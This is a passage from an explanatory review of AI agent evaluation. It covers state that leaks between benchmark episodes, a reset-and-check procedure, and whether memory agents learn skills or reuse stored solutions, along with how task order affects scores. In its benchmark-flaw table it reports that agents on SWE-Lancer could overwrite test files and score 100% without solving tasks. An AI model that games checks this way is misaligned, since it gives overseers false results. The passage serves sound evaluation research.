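| eICU (memory bank) | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| Slack (conversation history) | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |

Cleaning worked much better on Slack because the rules existed only as text in the conversation, so deleting the text removed them. EHRAgent's memory bank also stored code, which could still apply a rule even when the cleaned question looked harmless. For example, one user asked for the size of a change in a patient's breathing rate, without its sign, and the agent's code calculated the difference between the highest and lowest readings. The cleaning step deleted the user's instruction but kept the code, so a later user who asked for the ordinary change received 26 instead of −1.

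Procedural rules were the hardest to remove from code. A rounding rule may sit in a single function call, but a counting method can affect the whole program. The researchers attribute the weaker results on MIMIC-III to its complicated database, which makes new code harder to write and so makes the agent more likely to copy the stored solution.

Many of these failures were hard to notice because they produced a wrong answer rather than no answer, and a wrong number looks like any other result. Before cleaning, 98% of the contaminated attempts on eICU ended in a wrong answer and 2% ended with no answer. On MIMIC-III, 59% ended in a wrong answer.

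The study measures wrong answers caused by shared state. It could not have found inflated scores, because the agent already succeeded at every later task without the added interaction. To measure the net effect of shared memory, an evaluator would also need tasks that the agent usually fails.

The 57–71% range is also a poor guide to how often such errors happen in practice. The researchers chose rules that would cause errors and later tasks that resembled the original requests. EHRAgent retrieved four entries from a memory bank of only five, so the new entry was very likely to be among them. In a memory bank with thousands of entries, the harness might seldom retrieve it. The differences between types are uncertain too. Each semantic percentage, for instance, comes from three rules and at most 27 attempts.

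The comparison between conversations and code has a similar weakness, because the Slack and hospital tests also differed in their tasks and scoring. The researchers checked EHRAgent's answers against known correct ones, while GPT-4o judged whether the Slack agent had followed the earlier user's rule. Individual EHRAgent cases provide stronger evidence, because the code still produced the error when the instruction was gone.

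### How much benchmark error comes from leftover state?

Zhu and colleagues turned their review of 17 benchmarks into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which helps developers check tasks, grading and reporting for flaws. Three of its requirements concern isolation: developers should clear all old data and state before each new task, keep agents away from the reference answers, and freeze the environment at release.

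Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Only BIRD, which tests whether a model can turn questions into database queries, failed the requirement to clear old state. Its evaluation code neither protects the database from changes nor rebuilds it between runs, so one query could alter the data for the next. SWE-Lancer and KernelBench did not prevent agents from accessing the reference answers, and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, depended on live websites that could change.

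Passing the checklist does not guarantee isolation. WebArena passed because its state "is cleared between runs", but restoring the sites once per agent does not meet a requirement to clean up before every task. SWE-bench Verified passed the requirement on reference answers, even though its repository history could contain later fixes.

The paper's best-known result is that benchmark flaws can cause errors of up to 100% in relative terms. For example, a reported score of 40% for an agent with a true success rate of 20% would be wrong by 100%. This figure covers every kind of flaw, and the main errors that Zhu and colleagues measured did not come from earlier episodes:

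| Benchmark | Cause of the error | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the test files | A score of 100% was possible without solving any task |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | The grader accepted empty responses on impossible tasks | 38% too high |
| KernelBench | The tests covered too few kinds of input | 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |
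| WebArena | The grader accepted some wrong or empty answers | 1.4–5.2% too high |

The websites' owners, rather than an agent in an earlier episode, changed the state involved in the OSWorld error, so resetting the agent's own computer would not have prevented it.

A later audit also found no clear case of leftover state. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong. The grader had rejected an acceptable result in 10.7% of the attempts, and the task was broken in 4.7%. All seven broken tasks came from OSWorld or AssistantBench, which uses the open web. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

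The auditors did not consider the task broken in any of the 46 attempts on WebArena and its visual counterpart. This suggests that leftover state does not often make those tasks unsolvable, but the sample is small. The auditors also saw only one episode at a time, so if an earlier agent had changed a record, they could have mistaken the result for the later agent's error. And because the audit covered only failures, it could not have found a task that was already complete because of leftover state.

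The risk from shared state is therefore well understood, but its usual effect on benchmark scores has not been measured. Evaluators can neither assume the effect is small nor use the 100% figure as an estimate.

### A reset procedure and a way to check it

The safest time to reset is just before each episode, because an agent or server that crashes may never reach a clean-up step at the end. The reset has to cover everything the agent can read or change, including services outside its container (an isolated package of software and files). If agents work in parallel, each needs its own copy of all of this.

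| Where state remains | Reset before the episode | Check in the next episode |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Start a new container or virtual machine from a saved image, and replace any shared folders | A file containing a random string is gone |
| Database | Restore a saved copy, including counters such as usage limits | A record with a random name is gone |
| Agent memory | Restore the specified starting notes, search index and conversation history | A random phrase is absent from the memory store and the prompt |
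| Caches | Clear saved web pages and tool results, including those the harness keeps | A test page that shows a new string each time does not return the old one |
| Credentials | Cancel old logins and access keys, and issue new ones | The server rejects the previous episode's login |

When a test is meant to start without memory, restoring the whole memory store is more reliable than cleaning its text, because rules can survive in stored code. Evaluators also need to clear the memory of running programs, including, as the KernelBench case showed, anything the grader calculated before it ran the agent's work.

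LatticeFlow's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)* applies the marker check to memory and files. In one session, the tester tells the agent a secret and has it write a unique string to a file. In a second session, the tester asks for both. In one of the company's sample results, the agent could not recall the secret but could still open the file.

A more complete check has three steps:

1. Plant a different marker in each place and confirm that it is there.
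2. Start another episode without a reset and confirm that the search finds every marker.
3. Reset everything, start a third episode and search again. Any marker that remains shows that the reset is incomplete.

The second step matters because a search that never finds anything would also appear to show a perfect reset. LatticeFlow checks memory by asking the agent, but the evaluator should also search the memory store directly. The agent may deny knowing the secret because the harness did not retrieve the note for that question, even though the note is still stored.

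Markers show whether added information has disappeared, but not whether a deleted product is back in the shop or an altered price is correct again. The evaluator can check both by comparing the restored files and databases with the saved originals.

Two short tests can then show whether the tasks still work. The first is to run a reference solution, which Anthropic recommends writing for each task to prove that it is solvable. Running it after a reset would reveal a missing record or file. The second is to run an agent that does nothing, which should fail any task that requires a change. Such an agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks even in a clean environment, so its score needs to be compared with a clean baseline. If it passes more tasks after other agents have used the environment, their leftovers are probably completing some of them.

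## Do memory agents learn a skill or reuse solutions to similar tasks?

Developers design memory agents to keep some of the information that a reset would remove. These agents save notes on each task and consult them on later ones. Their scores may rise during a benchmark because they are learning a skill, or because the benchmark contains many versions of the same task and an agent can use its notes on one version to solve the others. Which explanation fits depends on what the notes contain and how closely later tasks resemble earlier ones.

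### How a memory agent works

A memory agent goes through four steps for every task:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. A judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge may be the benchmark's grader or a language model that reads the transcript.
3. A memory writer, usually another call to a language model, turns the attempt and the verdict into an entry and stores it.
4. When the next task arrives, the harness searches the stored entries and puts the most relevant ones in the prompt.

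Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, express this loop in formulas. At step t, the agent has a memory M_t and receives a task x_t. The harness retrieves the relevant entries, R(M_t, x_t), and the model uses them to produce an output ŷ_t. The memory writer then combines the task, the output and the feedback f_t into a new entry,

m_t = h(x_t, ŷ_t, f_t),

and the harness updates the memory:

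M_{t+1} = U(M_t, m_t).

The function h determines what an entry looks like. U may only add the entry, or it may also merge or delete older ones. The model's weights don't change, so anything the agent learns must be stored in M.

Memory agents usually retrieve entries by similarity. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the harness converts tasks and memory entries into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and by default retrieves the four entries closest to the new task. An agent is therefore most likely to see notes from the tasks most similar to the current one.

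Agent Workflow Memory, a well-known method that Wang, Mao, Fried and Neubig introduced in 2024 for web agents, stores workflows. A workflow describes a goal and the steps that reach it, with placeholders for details such as a product's name. When the method learns during a test, it uses only attempts that a language model judged successful.

ReasoningBank (Ouyang et al., 2025) stores advice, with a title and short description for each entry. It derives this advice from failed attempts as well as successful ones. If an agent fails to find an order because it looked only at the first page of a list, ReasoningBank could store a reminder to check every page, while Agent Workflow Memory would store nothing.

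### When the grader's verdict enters memory

If the benchmark's grader acts as the judge, its verdict becomes part of the agent's memory. The verdict is often a single bit, "correct" or "incorrect", but it can help the agent a lot if the same task comes back.

Suppose an agent that knows nothing about a subject takes a multiple-choice test on it, with four options per question. The agent guesses, and the harness stores each guess with the grader's verdict. If the agent takes the same test again, it can repeat its correct answers and avoid its wrong ones. Its expected score rises from 25% on the first pass to 50%, 75% and 100% on the next three, whereas without memory it would stay at 25%.

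Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, gave their agents ten passes over the same tasks. Each memory entry has a value Q, which estimates how useful the entry is. After an attempt that used the entry, the harness moves Q towards the reward r that the attempt earned:

Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The harness then favours entries with a high Q, so the grader's verdicts influence which notes the agent sees.

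On HLE, a benchmark of expert-level questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 35.7% correctly without memory and 57.0% on its last pass with this method. Notes from other questions contributed almost nothing to the gain. Over ten attempts, the agent solved 60.6% of the questions at least once with the full memory, 61.0% when Zhang and colleagues limited it to feedback on its own earlier attempts at the same question, and 52.4% without any memory.

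A verdict can also raise the score because the harness uses it to decide when to stop. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. A hidden test program checked each attempt, and the harness stopped at the first success. With a fixed memory, the agent solved 28 tasks in one attempt and 51 in up to four. When a second agent wrote notes after each failure, the total was 53.

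The extra attempts added 23 solved tasks. The notes added two more, a gain that chance could easily explain. The note-writing agent saw the task, the failed transcript and one bit of information from the hidden test program. A later audit found no task-specific values in any of the 93 skills the agent had written.

Grader feedback can also keep bad examples out of memory. Wei and colleagues tested ExpRAG, a method that stores past attempts and retrieves similar ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it solved 59% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, in the main experiment. That fell to 25% when the memory also held failed attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no such drop on ALFWorld, but its success rate on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, fell from 46% to 27%. An agent in everyday use may have no grader to identify the failures.

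*Mem²Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent has no access to correct answers, as would often be the case in real use. Its memory writer relies instead on a language model's judgement, which makes mistakes but does not bring the answer key into memory.

| Method or study | Who judges the attempt | Does memory include failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory, when learning during a test | A language model | No |
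| ReasoningBank | A language model | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | A language model | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues | The benchmark's correctness signal | In a separate test |
| Zhang and colleagues | The task's reward signal | Yes |

Like any other stored note, grader feedback is contamination only if the agent would not get it in the setting the benchmark imitates. A programming agent can often run tests and see whether they pass, so a similar signal in the benchmark is realistic. A customer-service agent rarely finds out whether each of its answers was right, so if it gets that feedback after every benchmark task, its score reflects help it would not have in real use.

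### What a memory entry can carry

An entry can help with a later task in four ways, which differ in how far the benefit extends. The examples below are invented.

| Content | Example | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| A literal answer | "The shop's best-selling product in 2022 was a yoga mat." | The same task |
| A procedure for one template | "To find a year's best-selling product, open the sales report, enter the dates and sort by quantity." | Tasks from the same template |
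| Knowledge of one environment | "This shop's reports are out of date until you press 'refresh'." | Other tasks on the same site |
| A strategy that transfers | "After saving a change, reload the page and check that it is there." | Tasks in other environments |

A single entry may contain several of these. A stored transcript of a successful attempt could contain all four, and a higher score would not show which of them the agent used.

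A procedure for one task template can greatly increase the number of tasks an agent solves. SkillFlow, one of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used, has 166 tasks in 20 families, and the tasks in a family follow the same sequence of steps. In one family, the agent solved none of the eight tasks with the standard instructions and seven with instructions selected for that family. The selection used results from the same eight tasks, so the increase shows that a suitable procedure helps, but not whether the agent could have learned it in advance.

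The clearest example is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) used the game to test *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, a method in which a model keeps notes and code from earlier questions and revises them as it goes. GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% after it discovered a Python solution and reused it on later puzzles.

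A program works so well because the number of possibilities is small. Four numbers have at most 24 orders, the three operations between them can be chosen in 64 ways, and there are five ways to place the brackets. That makes at most

24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions.

A program can check them all almost instantly, while a model working in text can try only a few and may make arithmetic mistakes. Once the program is in memory, the model only has to insert four new numbers and run it.

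Memory did not leak answers to later puzzles, because the stored program contained only a procedure for one template. But the model had to work out that procedure only once, so the 99% does not show that it reasoned through each puzzle separately. The score also depends on how many puzzles remain after the model finds the procedure. Suppose a model solves 10% of puzzles without the program and all of them with it, and stores the program after the tenth puzzle. Its expected score is 91% on a benchmark of 100 puzzles but only 55% on a benchmark of 20.

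Whether this is a skill depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o can automate a repetitive job, as a competent programmer would, but poor evidence of how well it does arithmetic without code. GPT-4o may also have learned a more general lesson, such as writing a program whenever a problem has few possible solutions, but more puzzles of the same kind cannot test that.

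The benefit disappeared on more varied questions. Wei and colleagues ran two versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet on a mixture of mathematics, science, economics, engineering, philosophy and tool-use tasks. Both versions averaged 52% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 54% without memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they averaged 58% and 56%, compared with 59% without memory. Agent Workflow Memory also scored below the memory-free baseline with both models. Wei and colleagues were presenting their own methods, so their re-runs may not show the older methods at their best.

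### How WebArena's templates create near-repeats

Many agent benchmarks contain groups of similar tasks by design. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates. For example, one template asks for the best-selling products in a given period, and its tasks differ in the number of products and the dates.

In one pass through the benchmark, 241 tasks are the first from their template, and the other 571 (70%) come after at least one task from the same template. If the agent keeps notes, a similarity search is likely to find those on the earlier task. The old answer will often be wrong for the new dates, but the same sequence of clicks may still work.

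Agent Workflow Memory tested whether reusing solutions between tasks with the same template explained its results. On a subset of WebArena in which no two tasks shared a template, the method still outperformed the other autonomous agents in the comparison, so such reuse cannot be the whole explanation.

However, the test does not show that the agent learned a strategy that would work on other websites. The tasks all used the same few sites, so a workflow from one template could show the agent where to find a site's reports or how its search page works. The test also does not establish whether the gain depends on task order, which later studies examined by shuffling the tasks.

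### Do gains rise with task similarity?

If memory agents mostly reuse earlier work, they should gain most on benchmarks with tasks that resemble one another. Wei and colleagues found this pattern with ReMem, their method, which lets an agent discard unhelpful notes while it works. They represented each dataset's tasks as vectors, measured similarity by how close the vectors were to their common centre, and compared this similarity with ReMem's gain over a simpler baseline.

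The linear correlation was 0.717 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.563 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's success rate rose from 50% to 92% on ALFWorld, where tasks are similar. It fell from 23% to 13%, a difference of three problems, on AIME-25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems with little in common.

These correlations come from only about ten datasets, so they are imprecise, and one of 0.563 could arise by chance even if similarity had no effect. There are also exceptions, such as GPQA, where Claude's score rose from 56% to 67% even though the science questions are varied.

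The datasets differ in task length as well as task similarity. ALFWorld tasks take many steps in a simulated house, while each AIME-25 task is a single question. An agent may benefit more from memory on long tasks because there are more mistakes to avoid.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more direct comparison that kept the tasks and model the same. Notes from other tasks raised the share of tasks solved at least once by 9.0 percentage points on operating-system tasks and by 5.1 on ALFWorld. Such notes had made almost no difference on HLE, whose questions had an average similarity of only 0.186.

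Neither result shows that agents copied answers, because similar tasks also make it easier to reuse procedures and knowledge of the environment. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator has to inspect the stored entries or test the agent on tasks whose answers cannot be in memory. Ideally, the evaluator would also use a matched persistence control to measure how much the memory contributed.

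Zhang and colleagues also ran a test of this second kind, in which they stopped updating the memory after training and gave the agent tasks it had not seen. Success rose from 83.6% without memory to 97.9% with it on ALFWorld, and from 67.3% to 74.6% on operating-system tasks. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it rose only from 48.5% to 50.8%. These are the best validation results for each method, so the gains may be smaller on a fresh test.

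### Memory from 16 tasks, tested on 86 others

The strongest evidence against simple answer reuse comes from the August 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, which used the τ²-Retail benchmark. In this benchmark, the agent handles customer service for an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow the shop's rules when changing an order.

The researchers divided the 114 tasks before the experiment. A second agent read the failures on 16 tasks and proposed changes to the memory. The researchers used another 12 tasks to check those changes and kept the remaining 86 for the final test, so the answers to those 86 could not have entered the memory.

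With the starting memory, which contained no learned content, the agent succeeded in 54.1% of its attempts on the 86 tasks. Eight of nine later versions of the memory, taken from three separate runs, raised success by 9.0 to 17.4 percentage points, and each of these gains is unlikely to be due to chance. With the ninth, success was only 3.8 points higher, which could be due to chance. The harness had not used that version on any of the 86 tasks, so it served as an accidental control.

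The agent seems to have learned mainly to finish what it had agreed to do. Without the new system, it often reached an agreement with the customer but never changed the order. It made none of the required changes in 42% of the episodes that called for a database change, compared with 16% with the full system.

A separate experiment on all 114 tasks supports this conclusion. Stored skills alone raised success by 2.0 points, which could be chance. A checked list of the customer's unfinished requests, without the skills, raised it by 23.9 points. The improvement therefore came more from checking what remained to be done than from stored solutions. Such checking could help in many settings, although in this system it depended on rules written for the shop's tools.

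The held-out tasks were new, but all 114 tasks involve the same shop, tools and policies, so the result shows transfer to new requests in a familiar environment. Some of the study's headline results are also weaker evidence of transfer than the test on the 86 held-out tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 58.3% to 76.1%, for example, covers all 114 tasks, including the 28 that the researchers had used to build and check the memory.

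In the airline version of the benchmark, Yu and colleagues tested two memories on 25 and 29 unseen tasks, and neither produced a difference distinguishable from zero. The agent already succeeded in 73% and 81% of its attempts on these tasks, and the harness used the memories on only about half of them. The researchers suggest that the failures worth repairing were in the tasks already used to build and check the memory.

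This limits the claim that memory transfers, but it is only weak evidence against transfer. With 25 tasks, each task accounts for 4 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate gain. In 13 attempts to build a shared memory for Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks have little in common, no proposed change passed the study's checks.

### Transfer between coding benchmarks

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory helps an agent beyond a familiar environment. The study used six coding benchmarks, ranging from short programming puzzles to machine-learning research. For each benchmark, the agent's memory contained only entries from the other five.

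They compared four formats. Trajectories list the agent's commands and their results, and workflows keep only the useful steps, as in Agent Workflow Memory. Summaries describe what happened and why, while insights give general advice in the style of ReasoningBank. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. These are the results for GPT-5-mini:

| Memory | Tasks solved |
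|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.4% |
| Workflows | 53.8% |
| Summaries | 54.6% |
| Insights | 56.0% |

The gain of 3.7 percentage points from insights is about 18 more tasks out of roughly 490. Part of it could be due to chance, but insights also helped DeepSeek V3.2 by 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder by 1.8. These gains are much smaller than the 9 to 17 points within the same shop or the 89 points on the Game of 24. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and tasks, but it fits the idea that memory helps less as tasks become less alike.

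The insights seem to have helped mainly by improving the agent's working habits. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 examine tasks that the agent solved only with memory. It attributed 5.5% of the gains to a transferred algorithm or programming strategy, and most of the rest to practices such as inspecting code before editing it, following the required output format and testing changes. In one case, advice from a programming puzzle to write quick tests helped the agent fix a bug in the web framework Django. But GPT-5 made these judgements after the fact, and the agent might have solved some of the tasks on another attempt without memory.

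Specific notes carried more risk than general advice. In one case, the agent caused an error by following commands from a stored trajectory that did not suit the new task. In another, it used R's method of writing files in a C++ task. General advice could also mislead. Some agents relied on quick checks of their own and overlooked the task's requirements.

The researchers also tested whether more general insights worked better. They asked a language model to guess the original task from each insight, and classed the insight as specific if the guess was close and general if it was not. On three benchmarks, the agent solved 53.4% of tasks with general insights and 52.3% with specific ones. This difference is in the expected direction but too small to settle whether general insights work better.

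In a final comparison on the same three benchmarks, Kim and colleagues ran ReasoningBank with 97 entries from the benchmark under test. The agent solved 60.1% of the tasks, compared with 58.4% without memory and 63.0% with 431 insights from other benchmarks. If gains came mainly from near-repeats, entries from the same benchmark should have helped more. But the insights from other benchmarks may have helped more because there were more of them, and two of the three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, consist of individual problems rather than variations on templates. The result could be different on WebArena, where most tasks closely resemble another task.

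## Why do task order and repeated runs change a memory agent's score?

Because a model's output varies, a memory agent may solve an early task in one run of a benchmark and fail it in the next, and the memory writer then stores different entries. The agent uses those entries in later episodes and adds more. Each result therefore depends on what happened before it, which is called path dependence, and a run's score depends partly on the order of the tasks and on luck near the start.

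*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in WebArena's map tasks. The map website's route planner did not always load, so the agent sometimes estimated travel times from the straight-line distance between two places. When the grader accepted one such answer, the memory writer recorded the method as a reliable fallback. Chance seemed to determine when this note first appeared. The earlier it appeared, the more often the harness retrieved it for later tasks.

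### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

The earlier example with five task templates can show how much memory widens the margin of error. With memory, the agent solves the first task of a pair with probability 0.4, the second with probability 0.6, and both with probability 0.36. If the two results were independent, it would solve both with probability 0.24. The difference is the covariance, which measures how far the two results rise and fall together:

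0.36 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12.

Each result on its own has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the variance of a pair's mean is

(0.24 + 0.24 + 2 × 0.12) / 4 = 0.18.

Without the covariance, the variance would be 0.12. The true variance is therefore 1.5 times what the usual formula gives, so the ten tasks contain about as much information as 6.7 independent ones.

An evaluator could correct for this by treating each pair as a single unit, but only because the notes in this example never affect another pair. In a real run, all the tasks share one memory, and even weak correlations between their results can greatly increase the variance of the score. If any two results on an 812-task benchmark had a correlation of just 0.01, the variance would be about nine times the usual estimate and the standard deviation about three times.

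A single run cannot show how much early luck changes a memory agent's score, because the same luck affects every later task in that run. The evaluator has to repeat the complete run, starting with an empty memory each time, and calculate the margin of error from the scores of whole runs.

*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports four runs of its agent on 600 ALFWorld tasks, each in a different shuffled order and starting with an empty memory. The scores ranged from 57.5% to 63.8%, with a mean of 61.1%. The 95% confidence interval from these four scores is 56.4% to 65.8%. Treating all 2,400 attempts as independent would give roughly 59.1% to 63.0%, less than half as wide. The first interval is wider partly because four runs give an imprecise estimate of the spread.

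### Three runs of the same experiment

Ye and colleagues repeated complete runs of two well-known memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. They used WebArena, VisualWebArena (whose tasks also require the agent to interpret images), and SCUBA (a benchmark of office tasks in customer-management software). GPT-5-mini both performed the tasks and wrote the memories. In each of the main experiment's three runs, the agent took the tasks in their default order, from the lowest task number to the highest.

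Scores varied even without memory. On WebArena's 180 tasks for the code-hosting site GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across 24 comparisons, covering two memory methods on 12 groups of tasks from the three benchmarks, memory increased the standard deviation in 17, and by more than 50% in 11 of those.

Each increase in standard deviation is weak evidence on its own. With three runs each, a difference is significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test only if one standard deviation is more than six times the other, and only one of the 24 cases meets that threshold. The comparisons also aren't independent, because both methods share the same no-memory baselines. On SCUBA's administrator tasks, both methods had standard deviations of only about 2 points, but they looked far more variable than the baseline because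 its standard deviation was unusually small, at 0.3 points.

The pattern was less consistent with other models. Across six groups of WebArena tasks in two orders, ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 8 of 12 cases with GPT-5-mini, 7 of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is therefore uncertain whether memory usually makes scores more variable. But with all three models, scores differed enough between runs to make a single run unreliable.

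Repeated runs also weaken the evidence that memory helped. In the default order, ReasoningBank raised the average WebArena score from 54.8% to 56.3%, a 1.5-point gain (p = 0.23). If memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur in about 23% of such experiments. With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value fell to 0.07, so a small benefit is plausible but not established. Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.7 points below the baseline.

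The original ReasoningBank study reported a much larger gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks. In the new tests, the same model improved from 49.0% to 51.0% on all 812 tasks. The two studies used different harnesses and task sets, so the difference may not be due to chance alone.

Newer models can also produce very different scores from one run to the next. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory methods with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, running each combination in three shuffled task orders. On 50 customer-service tasks for a telecom company, GPT-5.4 with a method called A-Mem averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. If the results on each task were independent, the standard deviation would be at most about 7 points. This was the most extreme case, but Opus 4.7 with ReasoningBank scored 90% on the same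 tasks in all three runs. Each run had a new task order and new model outputs, so the experiment cannot show which caused the variation.

### What happened when the tasks came in a different order

Ye and colleagues also ran the two web benchmarks in shuffled orders. They tested the second shuffle only with GPT-5-mini. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Memory method | No memory | Default order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
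|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, GPT-5-mini | ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| WebArena, GPT-5-mini | Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| VisualWebArena, GPT-5-mini | ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| VisualWebArena, GPT-5-mini | Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ReasoningBank | 49.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | – |
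| WebArena, GPT-OSS-120B | ReasoningBank | 40.6 | 40.5 | 37.0 | – |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the agent's score by 1.5 points in the default task order but lowered it by an average of 4.5 points in the shuffled orders. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders than in the default one.

The researchers attribute the WebArena result to a hidden curriculum. In two of the three task sequences they plotted, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% after about task 150. WebArena's creators may have written the easier tasks first. An agent that starts with easy tasks can fill its memory with working solutions before it reaches the hard ones.

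A change to the five-template example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each pair has an easy task, which the agent solves with probability 0.6 without memory, and a hard one, which it solves with probability 0.2. A stored solution to either task raises the chance of solving the other to 0.9. If the easy task comes first, the success rate on the hard one is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62,

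and the average for the pair is 0.61. If the hard task comes first, the success rate on the easy one is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66,

but the average is only 0.43. Memory adds 21 points in one order and 3 in the other, although the tasks and the agent are the same.

Losing the curriculum can explain why the gain disappeared, but not why scores fell below the no-memory baseline. Either the notes lowered the scores or something else changed with the order, possibly the state of the websites. If the researchers did not restore the sites before every task, shuffling the tasks would also change what the agent found there. They compared all three orders with the same no-memory result. Running the agent without memory in each shuffled order would show how much of the loss came from the websites rather than the notes.

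Two shuffles are also a tiny sample of the possible orders. They gave similar averages on WebArena, so a single unlucky order is an unlikely explanation, but we can't tell from them how good or bad other orders might be.

### How unclear tasks produce bad notes

Ye and colleagues read some of ReasoningBank's notes to find out why memory did harm. They concluded that the tasks and the environment were underspecified, meaning the memory writer lacked information it needed to draw the right lesson.

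For example, the memory writer had no information that the agent could only use a browser. Its notes repeatedly included advice to solve tasks through an API, a software interface that the agent could not use. Other notes included advice to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

Some tasks were ambiguous. In one, a user who ground their teeth asked the agent to show them something that could help. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave medical advice and failed. The memory writer then recorded a lesson about asking for a patient's details before giving such advice.

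Grader errors had a similar effect. In another task, the agent correctly answered that the user had spent $0.00 at a shop on a certain day. The grader expected "0" and rejected the answer, so later agents received a note to look for purchases under other accounts.

Ye and colleagues then gave the memory writer three kinds of additional information:

- the grader's criteria and its verdict on each one
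- messages showing which browser actions had failed
- instructions to record how the site works and to avoid advice about APIs, other websites or user confirmation.

Together, these changes raised ReasoningBank's WebArena score from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. Both scores were still below the 54.8% scored without memory.

The researchers report that the changes removed 31% of the degradation but do not say how they calculated this. The average gain of 2.0 points is about a third of the 6-point gap between ReasoningBank's default and shuffled scores, so they probably used that gap. Measured against the no-memory baseline, the gain would be about 44% of the loss. Either way, more than half of the loss remained unexplained.

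The grader's criteria can also include parts of the correct answer, so the gain does not come only from clearer instructions. In one example, the criteria named a best-selling product that the agent had missed. The agent saw the criteria only through notes written after the task, and each task came up once per run, so it could not repeat the answer on the same task. But the product name could still help it answer a later question about the same shop's sales.

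Ye and colleagues gave the memory writer the benchmark's true verdict on each episode, so even the original notes were based on correct feedback in most cases. They found the language-model judge that both methods normally use too unreliable for their analysis. Apart from mistakes in the grader, bad judging therefore can't explain the losses, but the results do not show how the methods would perform without a grader.

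### Is easy-to-hard the best order?

In *Evo-Memory*, Wei and colleagues found the opposite of what the curriculum explanation might suggest. They sorted ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks by difficulty and ran three memory methods in both directions. ExpRecent, the only one of the three not described earlier, keeps short records of the most recent tasks. These are the average success rates on the two benchmarks:

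| Method | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|
| ReMem | 77% | 81% |
| ExpRAG | 57% | 69% |
| ExpRecent | 57% | 60% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that lessons from hard tasks transfer better. In the example with easy and hard pairs, hard-first order also scores higher if a solution to the easy task does not help with the hard one. The easy-first average then falls from 0.61 to 0.40, while the hard-first average stays at 0.43.

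The study gives no error bars for these results, which limits the evidence. ReMem's advantage is about four tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. ExpRAG's advantage of about 13 tasks on each is harder to attribute to chance, but a single early success can affect many later tasks.

The results do not directly contradict those of Ye and colleagues, who compared an easy-to-hard order with random orders, not with its reverse. Shuffling can also separate similar tasks that the default order kept together, which may help or harm the agent. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tested a system that uses memory to predict what an agent's environment will return next. On ALFWorld, the system's predictions were 38.0% accurate when tasks were grouped by type and 42.4% accurate when they were shuffled. The researchers suggest that varied early examples gave the system more useful memories.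 No single order seems to be best for all memory agents.

### How to randomise the order

A practical test of a memory agent could follow these steps:

1. Draw several random orders before the test begins and use the same ones for every method.
2. Restore the environment and empty the memory before each run.
3. Run each order with and without memory, so that the two scores differ only in memory and chance.
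4. Repeat some orders, to see how much scores vary when the order stays the same.
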